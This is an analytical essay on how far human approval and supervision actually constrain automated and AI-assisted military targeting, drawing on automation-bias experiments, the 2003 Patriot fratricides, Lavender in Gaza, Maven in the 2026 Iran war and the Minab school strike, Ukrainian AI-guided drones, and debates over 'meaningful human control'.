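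In this experiment people also gave an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who reviews six vehicles already labelled as probable launchers gets the advice first and may do worse than the cadets.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

A supervisor on the loop, by contrast, spends most of the time waiting. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the US Army's air defence centre, asked his researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, recounts the exchange in *Patriot Wars* and doubts that anyone can do the job reliably.

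One reason is that attention declines when nothing happens. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They caught 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant. When watching the engines was their only task, this difference disappeared and they caught most of the failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which also found across other studies that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine. A force that improves its software can therefore expect its supervisors to check it less.

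A supervisor who notices a problem may not understand it. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, and then making the system fail. People who had let the system make all the decisions understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had stayed involved. For a supervisor with 15 seconds to veto a gun's fire, that delay may take up all the available time.

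Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the person with the rest, which tends to be the hardest. The person also gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work. An air defence operator may watch a computer classify ordinary aircraft correctly for months, then have to classify the one track that fits no pattern.

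Lapses of attention and loss of awareness affect supervisors more than people who approve targets, because an approver gets a prompt for each target. But an approver who has just accepted fifty good proposals in a row is in a similar position to a supervisor. Bainbridge's point applies to both roles. If software sorts hours of drone video and passes on only the doubtful vehicles, the approver judges the hardest cases without having seen the easy ones that would have taught them what normal traffic looks like.

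### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can operate with a human in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). According to Hawley, engineers borrowed the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for nuclear war, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles left crews too little time to direct each shot.

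On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it began its descent to Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and launched.

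The summary describes a crew who checked the track and then launched the missile, which suggests a human in the loop, although it does not state the firing mode. It lists "autonomous" operation as one cause of the accident, meaning that the battery was poorly connected to its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

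The British board found several other causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second kind of query. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

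Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot. Hawley recounts that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so once a launcher was ready the system fired, within a few seconds by CNA's account. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

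The accounts differ on what the computer had detected. Hawley thinks that electromagnetic interference caused the track and that the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, then found the jet with its own seeker. CNA says that the system misclassified the jet itself, which an American radar aircraft was already reporting as friendly, and that the operator gave the order without examining the track.

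Putting the launchers on standby had in effect put a human back in the loop, but the director approved the launch without realising it. He then had only the few seconds before launch and the missile's flight time to stop the attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board had judged with hindsight.

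These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period. If Patriot computers had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would then have been false, even though the system had classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly.

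*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but that little of this reached the crews' training or procedures. Patriot's organisational culture encouraged "trusting the system without question", and units put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and judged the crews' standard too low for such a lethal system. Automation bias would be hard to separate from obedience here, because the operators did what their instructors had taught them.

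### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

As an illustration, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors he looks at. If he reviews every target, he catches 60 errors and 40 wrongful attacks go ahead. If he has time to review only 80 percent of the targets, he sees 80 errors and catches 48. He misses the other 32, and a further 20 are among the targets nobody reviewed, so 52 wrongful attacks go ahead.

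| Arrangement | Errors reviewed | Errors caught | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000, catches 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Reviews 800, the rest go ahead | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Reviews 800, the rest wait | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Hurries through all 1,000, catches 45% | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The second row describes a human on the loop, and the third a human in the loop. The third has the fewest wrongful attacks but leaves 180 correct targets waiting. In the last row, the reviewer clears the queue by spending less time on each target. This improves on the second row only if the reviewer still catches more than 48 percent of the errors.

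Better software helps less if the reviewer relaxes. If engineers halve the errors from 100 to 50, but the reviewer is now used to good proposals and catches only 30 percent of the errors, wrongful attacks fall only from 40 to 35. If he catches 20 percent, they stay at 40.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60 percent of what the first had missed would reduce 40 wrongful attacks to 16. In practice, two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistake. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that, according to Central Command's investigation, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a missile.

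### Checking a model that nobody can see into

All this assumes that a reviewer can recognise a wrong target by examining it. Maoz disputes this in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion* (MIT Technology Review, 2026). He argues that people overseeing AI are "effectively flying blind" because they do not really understand its inner workings. An approver can see the model's recommendation but not how the model reached it, and so cannot tell a sound recommendation from one that rests on a coincidence in the data.

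How much this matters depends on what else the approver can check. If software flags a truck as a rocket launcher and the picture shows launch tubes, an officer can confirm the target without knowing anything about the model. But when software flags a man as a fighter because of his phone calls and movements, there may be no picture that settles the question, and the officer needs to know which calls and why they count. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which completely hid one identifying feature, were somewhat like the second case. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, when they were least able to judge the advice.

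Commanders cannot directly observe a human analyst's reasoning either, so they rely on the analyst's record and ask questions. They can also check a model's record, but it is a useful guide only if the tests resembled the war in which the force uses the model. They can ask the model to explain a recommendation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation.

The Patriot cases suggest that making a system's reasoning visible would not be enough. Engineers had programmed the criteria that classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Army could have examined those criteria before the war, but a crew with one minute could not. Opaque models make that earlier examination much harder, so more depends on testing and on the operator.

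### What improves performance

The Army first tried training, adding scenarios like the two shootdowns after 2003 and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. In 2005 and 2006 the Army Research Laboratory followed a unit preparing to test new Patriot software, and found that the unit completed its training events but missed its performance objectives for individuals and crews. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training remained too short and that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. American forces still shoot at their own aircraft. In December 2024 a Navy cruiser shot down a fighter from the carrier it was escorting, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

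This record shows how badly an army can train its crews, but we can infer little from it about how well a properly trained crew would do. The West Point results are encouraging, though nobody assigned people to the academy at random, so its training may not explain the results.

There is better experimental evidence for forced cross-checks, though it comes from civilian tasks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. Explanations alone are a doubtful remedy for misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify the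 output independently, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase such trust.

Showing the machine's uncertainty can help too. In a 2006 simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Those who saw its confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a confidence display can mislead a crew if its numbers are wrong. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to the description, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no better.

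The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. The 1993 flight experiment suggests that a supervisor with no other task catches far more failures, but it did not involve weapons or fear. Commanders can also reduce the number of decisions people make under pressure. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity in an area beforehand and placed snipers early so that troops would need less artillery. Civilian casualties from its operations fell without apparent harm to its missions, according to CNA. Several changes happened at once, so it is hard to tell which worked.

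After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot was defending, so nobody learned how the rule would have affected missile defence.

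## What has human approval amounted to in recent wars?

A Patriot crew judges a few tracks at a time. In Gaza and Iran, software proposed thousands of ground targets, and the armed forces using it say that people made the final decisions. Ukrainian pilots often choose their own targets, but jamming can cut the radio link before the drone arrives, so nobody can call off the attack in its last seconds. The evidence from these wars is weaker than that on Patriot because the armed forces have published little and much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials.

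### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call. Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. People who scored above a threshold became possible targets, so the army could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold. +972 reported that the list held as many as 37,000 people at its longest.

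Two other systems worked alongside Lavender. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picked out buildings to bomb and produced targets "almost automatically", according to earlier +972 reporting that The Conversation summarises. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

An officer still had to approve each person as a target. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war this took about 20 seconds, and that the officer mainly checked that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings. The army did not require officers to look at the intelligence behind Lavender's choice. One source, whom Abraham calls B., said officers made further checks at first but later dropped them, as Common Dreams also recounts.

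Listening for a man's voice on a phone catches cases where Lavender has marked a woman, such as a wife who now uses a militant's phone. But the officers said Lavender also marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. Many of these people were men and would have passed the check.

According to Abraham's sources, the often-quoted error rate of 10 percent comes from the army's own test. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that roughly 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. The army then authorised wide use of the list. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people on it, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. How many of those 3,700 the army killed is not publicly known, because it did not attack everyone on the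 list and no public record shows which of the people it killed were on it.

The army could have spent longer on each review. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take one officer about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers working eight-hour days could finish in 16 days. Officers have more time to review a man on a list than an incoming missile. The military may have only a few hours to strike once he is at home, but officers can examine the case against him before then. Abraham found an explanation for the hurry in a 2021 book by a senior intelligence officer, who wanted machines to relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

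The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said the software's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about what that person did. The military could settle much of the argument by releasing records of how long officers spent on each case and what material they opened.

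Without such records, the 20-second figure rests on the recollections of anonymous officers. They had first-hand knowledge, but they described the early weeks of the war, and practice may have varied between units. +972 shared its material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so a second newsroom could examine it, but this did not add new witnesses.

Later inquiries supported parts of the account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the military had used up much of its prewar target list within days and then relied heavily on an unproven AI-based system to find more. The newspaper also described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, close to the limit of 15 or 20 that Abraham's sources gave for junior militants. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined four of the military's digital tools and concluded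 that they relied on incomplete data and rough approximations, though it worked partly from earlier press reports. These findings make it more believable that approval was hurried, but they don't measure how hurried it was.

How much blame the software deserves also depends on the limit on civilian deaths. An officer who correctly identified a junior militant could still approve a strike on his home and kill his family, and better checks on Lavender would not have prevented those deaths.

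### Iran: Maven and the pace of strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. KTVZ describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how the software detects a possible target and moves it into a queue for military leaders to consider. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, although a strike can quickly follow its recommendations.

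*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to hit "upwards of 13,000 targets" and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

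The same statement says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley does not define either measure. The seconds may be the time the software takes to turn a detection into a proposed target, and the hours may be the time staff take to agree on a plan. We cannot tell from either figure how long an officer spent deciding whether to strike.

We can't tell from the number of strikes either. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and planners had prepared some of the targets long before the war. If every target needed an hour of one person's time, 125 people could review all 1,000 in an eight-hour shift. Maven has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley. The pace is more worrying for targets that Maven found during the fighting, such as mobile launchers, because nobody could have reviewed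 those before the war.

Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

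Reports differ on what language models contributed. Claude, a model from Anthropic, was part of Maven even though the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest near the top of a ranked list is close to a suggested target. According to Newswav, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI helped staff sift data in seconds but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

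### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children. Video and fragments pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security notes that no country in the war other than the United States was known to operate them.

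The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website, so public information was enough to show that children went there.

The preliminary American inquiry traced the error to old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Intelligence officers are supposed to check such old data against newer imagery from another agency. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had listed the building as a factory and approved it as a target (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Another of the Post's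 sources knew only that a nearby arms depot was on the target list.

Accounts of AI's role have changed as more officials have spoken:

- In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people were at fault. Former military leaders said that the naval complex would have been on a list that planners had compiled over decades and lawyers had examined. Reviewers would also have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.
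- In July, three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency". This account appears in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the people planning the strike missed the analyst's note because the military's systems did not share information, according to The Decoder.
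- In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that goes further than the finding. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes.

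The claim that the intelligence was outdated is well supported, because reporters at several newspapers heard it from different officials. The evidence that Maven recommended the target comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and David Petraeus, a retired general, could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision. It remains unclear who approved the strike, how long they looked at the target, and whether they would have rejected it if Maven had not recommended it.

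If CNN's account is right, the software flagged the intelligence as old and people overrode the warning, so too much trust in the machine does not fully explain the officers' decision. They may have accepted its recommendation and dismissed its warning because both were the quickest things to do.

The school was a fixed target, so the pressure to hurry came from the plan to hit so many targets on the first day. Planners had added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Washington Post reporting in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data, and each took two hours to check. A team of 25 analysts could have checked them all in three days. A commander without 25 analysts could have left those 300 targets for later in the week.

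AI could have made the error more likely without causing it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures. An out-of-date database entry does no harm until somebody acts on it. If 2 percent of entries are out of date, a staff that works through 50 a week comes across one bad entry a week and has time to investigate it, while a staff that works through 1,000 a day comes across 20 a day. Software could also have helped catch the error by comparing old and new satellite images and pointing out the wall.

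Maven was 60 percent accurate and human analysts 84 percent, according to 2024 figures repeated by Air Force Times. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, because the reported failure concerned what people were using the building for, which a program can miss even if it recognises the building perfectly.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument holds whether or not Maven proposed the target, because the duty to take precautions is the same either way.

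### Ukraine: attacks after the link is lost

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut both the video and the commands, often near the target, where the defenders have put their jammers. Ukrainian developers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the target on the screen and software steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a drone locks on and continues after losing its signal. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) cites a pilot who described hitting what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away and said that it would have been impossible without AI guidance.

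In that arrangement, a human is in the loop when the drone receives its target, but nobody is in or on the loop after the link is lost. A drone that loses contact 500 metres from its target and travels at 25 metres per second flies for 20 seconds without human control. In that time, a soldier might surrender or an ambulance might stop beside the target.

Armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. An artillery shell takes about a minute to travel 20 kilometres, and the crew can't stop or redirect it after firing. The drone has the advantage of a camera, but its software has to keep following the right object, whereas the shell flies towards a place that someone chose. If the targeted tank drives behind smoke and a bus comes out, the drone might follow the bus. The public figures on hits don't show how often this happens.

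The best-known figures on Ukraine's AI-guided drones come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Breaking Defense (March 2025) reported her estimate that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 of them, or 0.5 percent of its drone purchases, though the true number might be much higher. These drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones, which would raise a 20 percent hit rate to between 60 and 80 percent. Bondar thought Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which would have meant about a million.

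That was an ambition, but later reports show rapid growth. Short-range drones began to receive AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in three months. That is about 110 a day. The source said most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The hit rates are less certain, since Bondar's estimate dates from early 2025 and both sides constantly change their drones and jammers.

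It is harder to establish how far the software also selects targets. Janes reports that the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets autonomously hunting supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. It is unclear from the published accounts how often a pilot confirms each truck and how often the drone attacks the first one it recognises.

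Ukraine's defence ministry has described drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment in the video (Euromaidan Press, 2026). But Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away.

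A few attacks appear to have had no human involvement in the final choice of target. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the claim, confirmed to New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats this one-off test as the most concrete confirmation so far of a machine killing someone without a human choosing the target.

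The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded against a wall. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people.

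Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was flying the drone, because it had no antenna and carried an Nvidia computer with images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. New York Times reporters photographed such a computer in debris from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, but such physical evidence is much stronger than a manufacturer's claim.

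People had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target and trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, so the deaths in Zaporizhzhia did not happen because software mistook a civilian object for a military one. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building, but would then have tried to blow up the tanks.

### What the distinction explains

For each of the four best-documented situations, this table shows what happens if the person does nothing, the time for the decision, and the check that would have mattered most.

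| Case | If the person does nothing | Time for the decision | The check that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, first weeks | No strike | About 20 seconds, according to officers | The intelligence behind the label |
| Minab | No strike | Unknown, but the target had been there for years | A recent image or the school's website |
| Ukrainian drone after lock-on | The strike goes ahead | None once the link fails | The pilot's look at the target before lock-on |
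| Zaporizhzhia | The strike goes ahead | None after launch | The choice of a petrol station |

The strikes that harmed civilians in Gaza and Minab went ahead because people approved them. A human in the loop protects civilians when the operator is asleep or overwhelmed, but offers little protection when the operator keeps approving strikes. If the Israeli army had instead put its officers on the loop, with 20 seconds to veto each of Lavender's targets, the results might have been much the same, differing mainly for targets that no officer reviewed.

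Neither case shows that human approval must fail. The officers in Gaza worked under orders that did not require them to examine the evidence, so we don't know how many errors they would have caught with ten minutes and access to the intelligence. At Minab the decisive mistake was already in the database, so another hour would have helped only if the final approver had used it to look for newer information.

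On 16 September 2026, five witnesses addressed this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which holds hearings in the US Congress but cannot pass laws. C4ISRNET's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI in Ukraine had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International warned that faster targeting makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

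The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon. Their argument that targeting now moves too fast for people to check fits the reports about Lavender better than it fits Minab, where the military had years to correct its records and apparently chose not to act on the warnings.

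Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than how autonomous it is. The last question bears directly on Gaza and Minab. Investigators could use a log of what an approver opened, which warnings appeared and how many seconds passed to distinguish an officer who examined a target from one who clicked through it, since both count as "in the loop". The log would not save anyone in the strike it records.

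In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired American general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike from AI that controls it. Lavender and Maven both nominally belong to the first group. But an officer who sees only a name and a label has little basis for disagreeing with the software. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgment can in this way become a procedure carried out without reflection.

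In Ukraine the distinction matters more, because one drone can move between categories during a single flight. The pilot is in the loop when marking a tank and can still stop the attack afterwards, but if the link fails, nobody can. A rule requiring approval of each target would permit this drone but forbid one that hunts for trucks by itself. A rule requiring supervision until impact would forbid both whenever the link might fail. Ukraine could then use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt, but the cable limits their range. It could also program its drones to break off when they lose contact, but Russian jamming would then protect tanks as well as any ambulances nearby.

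## What would make human control "meaningful"?

The term "in the loop" describes both an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is a man and one who spends an hour on the evidence. Many lawyers and philosophers therefore want a standard for the quality of what the person does, which most of them call "meaningful human control". The phrase has wide support but no agreed definition, and the same weapon can pass one version of the standard and fail another.

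### Why some writers want to drop the loop

DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by the loop. One of his objections is that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. For example, adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a car's distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, since they still steer and set the speed, but on the loop if it covers only keeping distance, since they just watch and stay ready to brake.

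His military example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet the US Air Force is developing as a "loyal wingman" to fly beside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2022 that the pilot of the crewed aircraft would essentially be "calling plays", like a coach in American football. It is unclear whether that pilot would be in, on or out of the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker, a legal scholar, says a human is always in the loop, because somebody wrote the code and chose to use the machine.

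A made-up engagement helps to compare these views. A pilot marks an area on a map and orders the wingman to shoot down any enemy fighter that enters it. Ten minutes later, 60 kilometres away, the wingman's radar picks up an aircraft. The software classifies it as an enemy fighter, puts a notice on the pilot's display and fires eight seconds later unless the pilot presses stop. The pilot is busy dodging a missile and never sees the notice. The pilot's order put a human in the loop if the loop is the whole mission, but the pilot was on the loop if it is only this one shot.

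DiNapoli also objects that a human in the loop need not meet any threshold of quality, since a person counts whether awake or asleep. He cites a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that lists nine roles a human can play in an automated decision, including correcting the machine's errors, taking the blame, and being a "warm body" who keeps a job. A person in any of the nine roles counts equally as a human in the loop.

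Focusing on the person in the loop also draws attention away from earlier human choices. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain and a chief petty officer. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, sailors at one station could take over the steering without the agreement of those at another, and the crew lost track of which station had it. Nobody who had developed or installed the system faced known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

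The last objection is that the loop misdescribes how people and machines work together. It suggests a single cycle with one machine at the centre and one person somewhere around it. Many people and programs contribute to a real targeting process, often weeks apart. DiNapoli would examine the whole arrangement, which he calls a hybrid human-machine system, and ask how much people control it.

These are good reasons to reject "there was a human in the loop" as proof that an attack was acceptable, but weaker reasons to abandon the terms. Most of the boundary problems go away once the speaker specifies which decision is meant. In the example, Rasmussen and Baker could both agree that the wingman fires if the pilot does nothing. This matters because a wingman that needed the pilot's approval would have held its fire. DiNapoli himself keeps the distinction. Two of the three kinds of control he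 proposes are "human-machine integration" and "system oversight", which he roughly equates with being in and on the loop.

### Article 36 and the "individual attack"

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. (DiNapoli traces it to a 2014 briefing for diplomats, but other accounts agree on the earlier paper.) Moyes wanted people to keep such control over "individual attacks", and set three requirements:

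- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

By 2016 Article 36 had changed its list to predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. The new first item puts part of the burden on engineers, which partly answers the complaint about the McCain.

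Under the 2013 version, whether the wingman passes depends on what counts as an attack. If the attack began with the order to patrol, the pilot started it with a positive action. If each missile launch is a separate attack, the pilot took no such action and the wingman fails. The phrase "individual attack" has the same boundary problem as the loop. The philosopher Wood (2026) points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the law does not settle this, because lawyers can treat a larger concerted operation as one attack. Under the 2016 version, it is also unclear whether eight seconds is "timely" for a pilot with a missile on the way.

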